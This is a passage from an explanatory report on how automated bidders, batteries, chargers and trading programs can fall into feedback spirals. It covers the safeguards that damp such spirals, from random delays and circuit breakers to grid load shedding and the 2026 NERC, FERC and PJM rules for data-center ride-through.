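Smoothing replaces an agent's latest reading with an average of several, and the kind of average matters a great deal. If the batteries respond to the plain average of the last M gaps, the total correction has to stay below M[1 − cos(π/M)]. The limits for several readings are:

| What the batteries respond to | Largest stable total correction |
|---|---|
| Latest gap | 2 |
| Average of the last 10 gaps | 0.49 |
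| Average of the last 20 gaps | 0.25 |
| Running average, half the weight on the latest gap | 6 |

A plain average lowers the limit because most of the readings in it are old. A running average, which mixes the latest gap equally with the previous average, would let even the ten batteries with k = 3 settle. But if the readings arrive one round late, its limit drops to 1, the same as without smoothing at that delay.

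The limit of 0.25 helps explain why Snap's controller got worse when it averaged spending over 20 updates. Averaging the multiplier worked better, but Snap did that over only 10 updates. In this simple model, averaging an agent's readings has the same effect as averaging its output, so the shorter window may account for part of the improvement.

Bids can also become unstable when a controller bases them on a very short period. *Lightweight Auto-bidding based on Traffic Prediction in Live Advertising* (2025) describes a controller that used only the adjacent time window. It spent evenly through the day, but its bid settings fluctuated violently in the campaign the paper plots. The proposed replacement kept the settings steadier and shifted spending to the evening, when ads were more effective.

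A platform can also make an advertiser's chance of winning change more gradually with its bid. Against a rival's bid of $1, an advertiser that raises its bid from 99 cents to $1.01 normally goes from always losing to always winning. If the platform multiplies the advertiser's bid by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, the chance of winning rises only from 45 to 55 percent. The drawback is that the lower bid often wins.

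Borgs and colleagues proved that budget-limited bidders converge in first-price auctions with random disturbances of this kind. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, the Borgs team had only numerical results for second-price auctions. Afiouni and Kroer extended the proof in *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* (2026) to other mechanisms in which payments respond strongly enough when all bids rise together. But randomness does not always prevent cycling, since values in the simulated three-bidder ring already varied at random and the bids still cycled.

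### Updates at different times

If agents act at different times, later ones can take account of what earlier ones have done, even without a fixed order. Suppose each of the ten batteries has a 30 percent chance of acting in each round. On average three act, and the average feedback factor is 0.1 instead of −2. In about one round in a hundred, seven or more act and the gap grows, but over many rounds it shrinks toward zero.

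The right probability depends on how many devices there are. With 100 batteries and the same 30 percent, about 30 would act at once and the factor would be about −8. Someone therefore has to lower the probability as more devices join. Waiting also makes each agent slower to respond to a real change.

In budget pacing, staggered updates do no harm where a bidder's own multiplier matters most. Afiouni and Kroer proved that, under this condition, bidders who jump straight to the highest multiplier their budget allows converge even if they update at irregular times. Staggering small updates in the three-bidder ring would not stop its cycle, which comes from how each bidder's price depends on the previous bidder in the ring.

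### One platform for many bidders

First-price exchanges commonly tell each bidder after an auction the lowest bid that would have won. *Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising* (Lahaie, Schaeffer and Zhou, 2025) studies this feedback when several ads share a commercial break. Suppose a 30-second break has room for one long ad or two short ones, and each of the three ads bids $10. The short ads win with a combined $20. The exchange could correctly tell each winner that a bid just above zero would have been enough, given the other's $10.

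If both short ads follow this advice, the long ad wins the next auction. The short ads then raise their bids back to $10, and the cycle repeats. An exchange that coordinates its advice would tell each short ad to cut its bid by just under $5, so that together they still beat the long ad.

Lahaie and colleagues simulated bidders that followed such advice in 10,000 auctions from an exchange's logs, for up to 20 rounds each:

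| Bidders | Auctions that cycled with separate advice | Share of the best possible value when cycling | Auctions that cycled with coordinated advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.4% | 96% | 0 |
| 4 | 1.3% | 88% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 83% | 0 |

Coordinated advice was about as fast, but it requires the exchange to consider many combinations of bidders, and real advertisers may ignore it. The exchange could also give nearly all of the saving to one of the two short ads without changing who wins, so whoever calculates the advice has some power over who benefits.

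A coordinator can also stop its clients from bidding against one another. *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes groups of RoS autobidders in which only the member with the highest value bids. In the three-bidder ring, this rule would remove the feedback completely, because no member would set another's price. But if each item had a reserve price of 1, the seller's revenue would fall to 3, from 6 at the balance point.

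Guan and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of learning rules, group members with similar values win at least as much in total over the long run as they would by bidding separately. They also found that every member gets closer to its return target if, roughly, the group's second-highest value exceeds outside bids by more, on average, than outside bids exceed the group's highest value. If members' values follow different patterns, the group can still gain, but individual members aren't guaranteed to.

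An ad platform and a group of buyers have different interests. In Alibaba's simulations, cooperation among bidders reduced the platform's revenue. An advertiser that hands over its bidding would find it hard to check who benefits from a calmer market.

Under central control, a single software error also affects everyone using the system, as Meta's overspending bug did in 2023. A hundred independently written bidding programs would be unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time.

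### Random delays for car chargers

Car chargers can avoid all starting at once, without a coordinator, if each waits a random time. If 100,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts all start when a cheap rate begins at 10 p.m., they add 700 megawatts at once. If each waits a random time of up to ten minutes, about 10,000 start every minute and demand rises by 70 megawatts per minute. With so many chargers, the number starting in a given minute typically differs from 10,000 by only about 95.

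On a grid with 30,000 megawatts of generation running and an inertia constant (H) of 5 seconds, the frequency would initially fall by 0.12 hertz per second if all the chargers started at once. With random delays, the chargers add just over 1 megawatt in the first second, which gives power stations time to raise their output.

After ten minutes the load is still 700 megawatts, and a transformer that serves ten of these cars must supply 70 kilowatts, possibly for hours. Random delays therefore protect the balance of the whole grid much better than they protect local equipment.

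Britain made such delays compulsory in *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*. By default, a charger must wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its rate. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, which would slow the rise in the example to about 23 megawatts per minute. The law firm CMS explains in *The future is smart* that the government wanted to reduce the risk to the grid when many chargers switch on or off together. The regulations also define weekday peak hours as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m., so many owners might set their chargers to start at 10 p.m.

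Owners can cancel the delay, and it does not apply while the charger provides certain demand-response services. That exception makes sense because a charger that waits ten minutes can't help with a sudden shortage. The regulations also require that the maximum delay can be changed remotely, so an operator can adjust it as the number of cars grows. But a mistaken command that set the maximum to zero for many chargers would synchronize them again.

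Random delays can worsen a spiral if chargers react to a live price that their own demand changes. A charger that waits ten minutes may act on an outdated price, so it should check the price again before it starts.

### Checking the grid and the neighbors

A device can also check whether others have already responded. In a second simulation by Nardelli and Kühnlenz, washing machines that had waited through high prices all started when the price fell. The researchers then made each machine respond to the voltage at its own connection as well as the price. Each machine that starts lowers the voltage, which makes the next one less likely to start.

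In the plotted run, the check made the voltage drops much smaller with the same prices and starting conditions. The paper gives no average over many runs, and its grid is a simple direct-current circuit, so the result supports the principle but not any particular voltage limit. If every machine measured the voltage in the same second, before any had started, they would all find it healthy and start together, so the check works better with random timing. Homes at the far end of a long line, where the voltage is lower, might have to wait more often.

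Tchawou Tchuisseu, Gomila and Colet (2018), in *Reduction of power grid fluctuations by communication between smart devices*, simulated one power plant and 1,000 devices that could coordinate directly. In the basic version, a device postponed switching on if the frequency was more than 0.05 hertz below normal, and ran the postponed task once the frequency was more than 0.06 hertz above normal. This reduced most fluctuations but made rare large ones more likely, because many postponed tasks sometimes resumed together, even with random timing.

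A device that could communicate with its group could switch on despite a low frequency if another member had recently switched off, since the swap left the group's total demand unchanged. Postponed tasks fell almost tenfold, and the frequency stayed within 0.06 hertz of normal when all the devices could communicate. In practice, groups of 250 were enough to prevent large swings.

The typical deviation rose from 0.026 hertz with the basic rule to 0.030 with communication, but it was still smaller than with no control. The increase is a reasonable tradeoff for avoiding the large swings that make equipment disconnect. Devices that could not communicate accumulated more postponed tasks, because the frequency allowed them fewer chances to catch up. All the simulated devices drew the same power, which makes swaps easier than they would be between a fridge and a car charger.

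### Dead bands, smoothed prices and varied settings

A dead band is a range of readings that an agent ignores. Snap's controllers have one, so they leave the multiplier unchanged when spending is close enough to plan. Suppose the ten batteries ignore any gap of up to 0.5 megawatts. A gap of 0.4 then stays at 0.4, but a gap of 0.6 still becomes −1.2 and then 2.4.

The band protects much better if the batteries correct only the part of the gap that lies outside it. A gap of 1 then becomes −0.5 and stays there, and the batteries settle from any starting gap below 1.5. Larger gaps still grow. Both versions leave small errors uncorrected.

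Operators can smooth an electricity price by moving it only a share g of the way from its old level to the newly calculated one. If the original feedback factor is −r, the new one is

1 − g(1 + r).

Moving the price halfway steadied the earlier example, but on the hot evening when the factor was −3, the same smoothing only changes the factor to −1, and the swings never fade. A smaller g would steady that market too, but customers would at first see even less of a justified price increase. Two-way bidding avoids this compromise.

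Giving devices different settings prevents them from all reacting at the same reading. German rules once made solar installations shut down when the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. Nardelli and Kühnlenz report that, as solar power spread, this setting could have removed up to 9,000 megawatts at once, about as much as ten large power stations produce, and caused a blackout in Europe. If the limits had been spread evenly from 50.2 to 50.7 hertz, each additional hundredth of a hertz would have disconnected 180 megawatts. Because losing generation lowers the frequency, the shutdowns would have stopped once supply and demand balanced again.

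Varying the limits is less reliable when each disconnection worsens the reading for those still connected, as it did for the ten solar farms, because the limits then have to be far enough apart to stop a cascade. Owners with the most cautious settings would also lose more sales than their neighbors.

Different software does not guarantee different behavior either, since language models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

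### Testing with copies and with strangers

*PlatformBid* (2026), a benchmark for bidding algorithms, includes a setting in which all 48 simulated advertisers use the same algorithm. This shows what could happen if a platform switched everyone to new software at once. Another setting mixes algorithms to check whether a new one helps its users without harming other advertisers. The benchmark also tests algorithms under changing conditions, such as promotional events.

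Tests with many copies can reveal a spiral that a small live trial would miss. Suppose new software would produce a total correction of 3 if everyone used it, and the old software does not react at all:

| Share of agents with the new software | Feedback factor |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.97 |
| 10% | 0.70 |
| 50% | −0.50 |
| 67% | −1.00 |
| 100% | −2.00 |

Trials with 1, 10 and 50 percent of agents would all be stable, but a developer who measured the factor at 10 and 50 percent could predict that swings would begin to grow at about two thirds.

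The number of copies in a test also matters. In the markets that Paes Leme and colleagues studied, a developer who tested only pairs or rings of four would have missed the cycling in rings of three and five.

Testers should start each copy in a slightly different state, because identical starting states can hide instability, as identical starting bids did in the two-bidder market. Simulations cannot predict individual bids far ahead in a chaotic market, so Anagnostides and colleagues recommend paying more attention to statistical properties, such as averages over time.

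A company usually cannot copy its competitors' agents. Suppose its own agents contribute 1.5 to the total correction and its rivals' contribute 0.4. The total of 1.9 is stable, but if an update raises the rivals' contribution to 0.6, the total passes the stability limit of 2, even though the company has changed nothing. The company could leave a margin for such updates, but if rivals might contribute up to 1.2, its own agents would have to stay below 0.8 and would correct real imbalances more slowly.

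Such a margin covers only rivals that react similarly. Tests with copies can be too pessimistic about a mixed market. The Q-learners, for example, kept bids low when they competed with each other but mostly did not when they faced other algorithms. Such tests can also be too optimistic, as with the language models that were steady among their own copies but not in a mixed group.

Even perfect copies of rival agents soon become outdated if the rivals are still learning, and the new agent's behavior may itself change the rivals. Testers can let simulated rivals keep learning, but only by rules the testers thought to include. Live conditions can also differ from simulations in simpler ways. *An Adaptable Budget Planner for Enhancing Budget-Constrained Auto-Bidding in Online Advertising* (2025) reports that the supply of impressions varied more in the live system than in simulations, especially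 for advertisers with low budgets. The developers limited how far the live planner could adjust spending.

Grid planners have a similar problem with equipment they do not own. NERC recommends that large customers supply models of their equipment, which would let planners test many sites together. Those models stay accurate only until an owner changes a setting, so owners would also need to report each change.

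## Limits, pauses and rules that stop a spiral under way

Smaller steps, random delays and tests with many copies of an agent make a spiral less likely to start. If one starts anyway, something has to interrupt it, often before a person can work out what is happening. The best-documented interruption took place in American financial markets on the afternoon of May 6, 2010.

### Five seconds in 2010

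On May 6, 2010, US share prices were already down because of worries about European government debt. Shortly after 2:40 p.m. they fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. Staff of the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed this "flash crash" in a report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Much of it concerns the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

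| Time (Eastern) | Event in the E-Mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 | High-frequency traders, which had been buying, start to sell |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders exchange over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
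| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| About 2:51 | The selling program finishes |

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. The mutual fund's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When the fast traders passed contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster.

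A simple model shows when this loop would run away. If each contract the program sells leads to c contracts of trading in total, its sales follow

sales next = 0.09 × (other trading + c × sales),

and the feedback factor is 0.09c. Sales level off if contracts change hands five times (0.45) but grow without limit if they change hands twelve times (1.08).

In a second loop, buyers withdrew as the price fell, so each further sale pushed it down more. Just before the pause, the buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market were worth about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

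An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) triggered the pause because waiting orders would otherwise have pushed the price too far at once. For five seconds, traders could enter and cancel orders but not trade, and buyers returned during that time. The mutual fund's program still had more than half of its contracts left and kept selling as the price rose, so the recovery did not depend on its stopping. This is good evidence that the pause broke the loop among the other traders, though nobody can know whether buyers would have returned without it.

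The pause covered only futures. Individual shares kept falling, and some traded for a cent. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all made at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40.

Researchers and officials still disagree about what caused the crash, though their disputes have less bearing on what stopped it. CME objected that the selling program accounted for less than 9 percent of the volume while it ran. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell, which suggests that they worsened the crash by trading as usual. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin concluded in 2017 that market conditions and the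 mutual fund's sale could have caused the crash without him.

### Circuit breakers and the rush to get out first

American exchanges already had a market-wide circuit breaker in 2010, but it required a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, which dropped only about 9 percent. The current version uses the S&P 500. A fall of 7 or 13 percent from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply late in the afternoon.

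Individual shares have their own limits, which for most large companies keep trades within 5 percent of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. These pauses can also cause problems. On August 24, 2015, exchanges paused 471 shares and funds a total of 1,278 times, which made it hard to price funds whose holdings had stopped trading.

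A common objection to circuit breakers is that traders rush to sell before a pause traps them. Suppose selling now costs a trader $1 a share through a worse price, and being trapped would cost $10 a share. Selling early pays if the chance of a pause is above 10 percent. Each early sale moves the price closer to the trigger and raises that chance for everyone else, so the circuit breaker itself creates a spiral. If the pause is so short that being trapped costs only 50 cents a share, selling early doesn't pay even if a pause is certain. A five-second pause therefore gives traders little reason to rush.

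China's experience in January 2016 fits this argument. Its new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. On January 7, prices fell 5 percent within 15 minutes of the opening, and the loss reached 7 percent within minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the rule after four trading days. Bad economic news was also driving prices down, so the episode does not prove that the rule caused the rush to sell.

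The American triggers are six percentage points apart instead of two, so prices can fall further after the first halt before trading stops again. The first trigger halted the market four times in March 2020, and prices never fell far enough to reach the second. An industry review concluded that the halts had calmed trading.

### Caps in ad markets

Ad platforms rely mainly on limits for each advertiser, such as a budget or a bid cap, which is the highest price the software may offer. These limits are not always strict. Google lets a campaign spend up to twice its average daily budget on a busy day, as long as it stays within 30.4 times that budget over a month.

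A bid cap does not stop bidders from driving one another's bids. Overture's bidding robots had caps, and their bids still cycled. Halving the caps of two competing robots would have halved the height of their cycle and made it repeat about twice as often.

Budget caps can pass a disturbance from one auction to others. Suppose three advertisers bid $4, $3 and $2 in a second-price auction, and the $3 bidder reaches its budget cap at noon. The winner then pays $2 instead of $3, so its return improves and its autobidder raises its bids elsewhere. The $3 bidder starts bidding again when its budget resets at midnight. If many campaigns reset at the same hour, they all start bidding again together.

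Budget caps limit how much advertisers can spend on a given number of ads. If 1,000 advertisers have $100 each and the market offers 10 million impressions, the average price cannot exceed $10 per thousand. If a fault makes them all spend while only 1 million impressions are available, the limit is $100 per thousand, so the price can rise tenfold even though every advertiser stays within budget. Meta's overspending bug in 2023 had a similar effect, although some campaigns also exceeded their limits.

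Spending alerts work only if someone is there to act on them, and Meta's bug began while most American account managers were asleep. A rule that automatically switches off a campaign is faster, but each advertiser has to set it up. Refunds repair some of the damage afterward, and Meta's refunds began 19 days later.

No major ad exchange is publicly known to have a market-wide pause triggered by prices. The nearest recorded case is Meta's emergency decision during the bug to stop serving ads on its Audience Network, one part of the platform. An automatic pause would also do more harm than in a stock market, because an investor can sell a share five minutes later, but the chance to show a visitor an ad is gone once they leave the web page. An exchange could instead limit how far prices may rise above their recent average while auctions continue. That would protect advertisers' money, but their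 bids could keep reacting to one another below the limit.

### Price caps and load shedding

Power has to keep flowing, so electricity markets cannot simply pause either. They limit the price instead, and separate equipment protects the physical grid. The Australian values in this table are in Australian dollars for the financial year 2023–24, and the European values apply to the continental grid.

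| Safeguard | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Australian price cap | $16,600 per megawatt-hour | The price can go no higher |
| Australian cumulative price threshold | Five-minute prices over seven days add up to $1,490,200 | A much lower cap, $600, takes effect |
| Fastest European reserves | Frequency leaves a narrow band around 50 hertz | Output changes in proportion, by up to 3,000 megawatts at a deviation of 0.2 hertz, within 30 seconds |
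| European load shedding | 49 hertz, with further steps down to 48 | Relays disconnect customers in stages, up to about 45 percent of demand |

A price cap limits the height of a swing without removing its cause. The unstable market from the discussion of real-time pricing has an equilibrium at $50 and a feedback factor of −1.2. If that market has a floor of $40 and a cap of $60, a price of $60 leads to a calculated price of $38, which the floor raises to $40. The next calculated price is $62, which the cap lowers to $60. The price alternates between the two limits indefinitely, and demand swings by 600 megawatts to either side of balance.

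Australia's cumulative threshold deals with prices that stay high for days. Averaged over the 2,016 five-minute intervals in a week, the threshold corresponds to a price of about $739. If the price is normally $100, it must stay at the full cap for about six and a half hours to reach the threshold. The rule acts far too slowly to stop programs that react every five minutes, but it limits how much a crisis can cost buyers. It triggered the temporary cap in New South Wales in 2024.

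Such a limit can also lead generators to withdraw supply. In June 2022, high prices triggered the lower cap in several Australian regions. The cap was then $300, less than some generators were paying for fuel, so they withdrew their offers. The market operator ordered power stations to run, then suspended the whole market for nine days. The suspension stopped the price mechanism but kept the physical grid running, which is the closest a power market comes to a stock market's halt. Regulators later raised the lower cap to $600.

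Reserves and load shedding act on the frequency directly. The European reserves respond by 15,000 megawatts per hertz, so they balance a sudden loss of 1,500 megawatts once the frequency has moved by 0.1 hertz. They cover losses of up to 3,000 megawatts, which is less than the demand that disconnected in Virginia in July 2026.

If the reserves are too small, relays start to disconnect customers. Suppose a grid with an inertia constant of 5 seconds loses 8 percent of its supply and has no reserves. The frequency falls by 0.4 hertz per second, from 50 hertz to 49 hertz in two and a half seconds. If relays then disconnect 5 percent of demand, the frequency falls by only 0.15 hertz per second. Disconnecting another 5 percent creates a small surplus of supply, and the frequency recovers.

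On August 9, 2019, a lightning strike in Britain led to the loss of about 1,900 megawatts of generation. When the grid's frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, relays cut off about a million customers, little more than a minute after the strike. The frequency was back to normal within five minutes.

Load shedding cannot lower a voltage that is too high, as Spain found in 2025. It can also worsen a shortage where rooftop solar panels produce more than their neighborhood uses, because cutting off that neighborhood removes supply from the grid.

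People can sometimes act in time when a failure takes minutes. On February 15, 2021, the Texas grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, protective equipment could have disconnected more power stations. Operators ordered utilities to cut off more customers, and the frequency recovered. Millions of people lost power, many for days, but the grid did not collapse.

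### What NERC asked for after the data center losses

When data centers switch to backup power within seconds, operators have no such margin. On May 4, 2026, after the first two large losses in Virginia, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), asks grid companies to take seven "essential actions" concerning data centers, crypto mines and other large computing sites:

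| Action | What grid companies should do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Collect each site's settings, including those of its backup power, and represent them in computer models |
| 2 | Study whether the grid survives if many sites drop out together |
| 3 | Review a site again when it grows, changes its settings or changes its use |
| 4 | Test new sites, if possible with the voltage 10 percent above and below normal |
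| 5 | Correct weaknesses that make correctly cleared faults cut off computing sites, and work with customers on ride-through |
| 6 | Install equipment that records how sites behave during disturbances |
| 7 | Set up direct communication between control rooms and sites |

Action 3 addresses models becoming outdated when an owner changes a setting. Action 5 is weaker than it looks because its target excludes demand reductions that customers initiate themselves, such as the Virginia losses, which came from data centers' own equipment. For such reductions, the alert asks grid companies to improve ride-through with their customers "where possible".

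Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and report their progress by August 3. The reporting involved 33 questions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). But the alert's seven actions are voluntary, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them. NERC's later summary, *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), says companies "must implement" them, which contradicts the alert. The alert places no direct duty on data centers.

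### What FERC ordered and PJM proposed

FERC can make such requirements binding. In June it told PJM that its tariff, its rules for providing service, appeared unjust and unreasonable. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) gave PJM and the owners of its power lines 60 days to defend the tariff or explain how they would change it. Among other gaps, the tariff did not require large customers to ride through disturbances, limit how fast their demand could change or let PJM disconnect them remotely.

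Remote disconnection would help in a shortage, or if a site's pulsing demand made the grid oscillate, but not if the grid had just lost too much demand. A mistaken command to many sites could also cause the kind of sudden loss of demand that the other rules are meant to prevent.

A month later, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) directed NERC to file its first mandatory standards for computing sites by December 31 and a plan for further ones by March 1, 2027. FERC wanted more certainty than NERC's voluntary timetable offered. The order itself sets no requirements for data centers.

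The draft standards in NERC's *Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) cover modeling data, communications, protection and the recording of disturbances. None has "ride-through" in its title, although NERC (2026) called ride-through a high priority in August. NERC also has to register the companies that own and operate computing sites before it can enforce the standards, and it has proposed rules for doing so (NERC, 2026).

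On September 8, seven weeks after its largest loss, PJM separately proposed ride-through rules that would require large computing sites to stay connected during faults that the grid's protection clears normally. David Souder, who heads PJM's system operations, called the existing situation "unsustainable" (PJM, 2026). PJM filed the proposal with FERC on November 16. The rules would start on January 16, 2027, and apply to sites of 50 megawatts or more (PJM, 2026). New sites would have to comply before connecting. Existing sites would have a year, so some could keep their present settings until January 2028.

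PJM says its rules would have lessened the effects of the July event if data centers had followed them. That is plausible, but a threshold for each site can miss the danger of many sites disconnecting at once. A hundred 40-megawatt sites would be exempt, yet if they had identical settings, they could together remove more demand than was lost in July.

NERC's threshold has also risen. Its spring draft would have covered sites of 20 megawatts. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the standards that passed NERC's final ballot in October apply from 50 megawatts. Howland (2026) reports in *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* that MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, proposed a similar limit for large customers, with a separate class for those with at least 25 megawatts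 of computing equipment.

### What was binding by December

*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC had also submitted its proposal to FERC by early December. NERC must meet FERC's deadlines, but neither NERC's standards nor PJM's new rules were binding on any data center yet. NERC's standards become enforceable only once FERC approves them, and PJM's tariff changes also need to take effect.

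Some data centers must already follow local ride-through rules. Dominion sets its own for large customers. In Texas, ERCOT requires detailed models to check that sites can meet its ride-through requirements, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026).

FERC may not accept everything that grid operators propose. In October it rejected most of a separate PJM plan to cut off large customers that had not arranged matching new generation. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC found the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. That plan concerned supply shortages, so its rejection is weak evidence of how FERC would treat ride-through proposals.

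*Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes broader reforms that operators filed in November. PJM would study new large customers and new power stations together in a single one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). Such a review could catch a shortage of local capacity, but it would not change how equipment reacts to a fault unless it also examined the equipment's settings.

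### Europe's duties for trading programs

Since May 2024, the EU's revised REMIT regulation has set binding rules for programs that trade power. REMIT prohibits manipulation and insider trading in wholesale energy markets. The revision covers trading in which a program decides details such as an order's price, timing or quantity with little or no human intervention.

Companies that use algorithmic trading must test and monitor their systems, set trading limits, prevent faulty orders and have a plan for when a system fails. They must also notify their national regulator and ACER, keep records and describe their strategies if the regulator asks. In ACER's 2026 figures, only a small share of registered companies had reported algorithmic trading, so regulators may not know which companies to ask about their strategies.

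A limit inside a company's own software can act in time, because it blocks an order before it reaches the market. But each company sets limits for its own orders, so the ten batteries in the opening example could all stay within their limits and still turn a shortage into a larger surplus. REMIT also requires controls against contributing to a disorderly market, but a regulator would have to show afterwards that one company's program had contributed to the disorder.

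*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, looks more broadly at AI in American infrastructure. It proposes applying established methods for managing risky technology to AI now, before these systems become too expensive to replace or correct. It compares the situation to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyberattacks that they still struggle to contain. The proposals are nonbinding advice to governments and companies.

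Pendleton and colleagues warn that as AI replaces workers, people will have fewer chances to step in during a failure or reverse a decision. On the grid, people gave up some real-time control long ago, since relays have acted without them for generations, and Britain's did so successfully in 2019. Losing the ability to reverse a decision may matter more. A utility that no longer has staff who can run its network without the software would find it hard to switch that software off, even with weeks of warning.

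### Which stops are fast enough

How long a person has to stop a disturbance depends on how fast it grows. If it starts at 1 percent of the size at which equipment fails and keeps doubling, it reaches that size after 6.6 doublings. An operator who needs five minutes to notice, decide and act can stop it in time only if each doubling takes at least 45 seconds. A relay that needs a fifth of a second can stop a disturbance that doubles every 0.03 seconds.

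| Measure | Speed of the failure | Is it in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic pause in futures trading | The price fell 1.7 percent in 15 seconds | Yes |
| Spending alert to an advertiser | Campaigns can use up a day's budget overnight | Only if someone is awake |
| Australia's cumulative price threshold | Prices can swing every five minutes | No, but it limits the cost |
| Automatic load shedding | Frequency can reach the limit within seconds | Yes, if frequency is the problem |
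| Reactors that Spain's operators connect by hand | The grid collapsed in under half a minute | No |
| Phone line to a data center | Most of the demand was gone within 24 seconds | No, but it helps with reconnection |
| Ride-through settings | Data centers can switch within a second | Yes, because the equipment stays connected |

The measures that work in time are automatic, but people choose their settings, and the wrong settings can do harm. The data centers' own controls also acted quickly, and they caused the losses. So although NERC's requests for settings, models and tests have no effect during the event, they may do more to prevent a repeat than its request for communication lines.

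Operators remain essential after the first seconds. A phone call is fast enough, for example, to keep data centers from all reconnecting at once.
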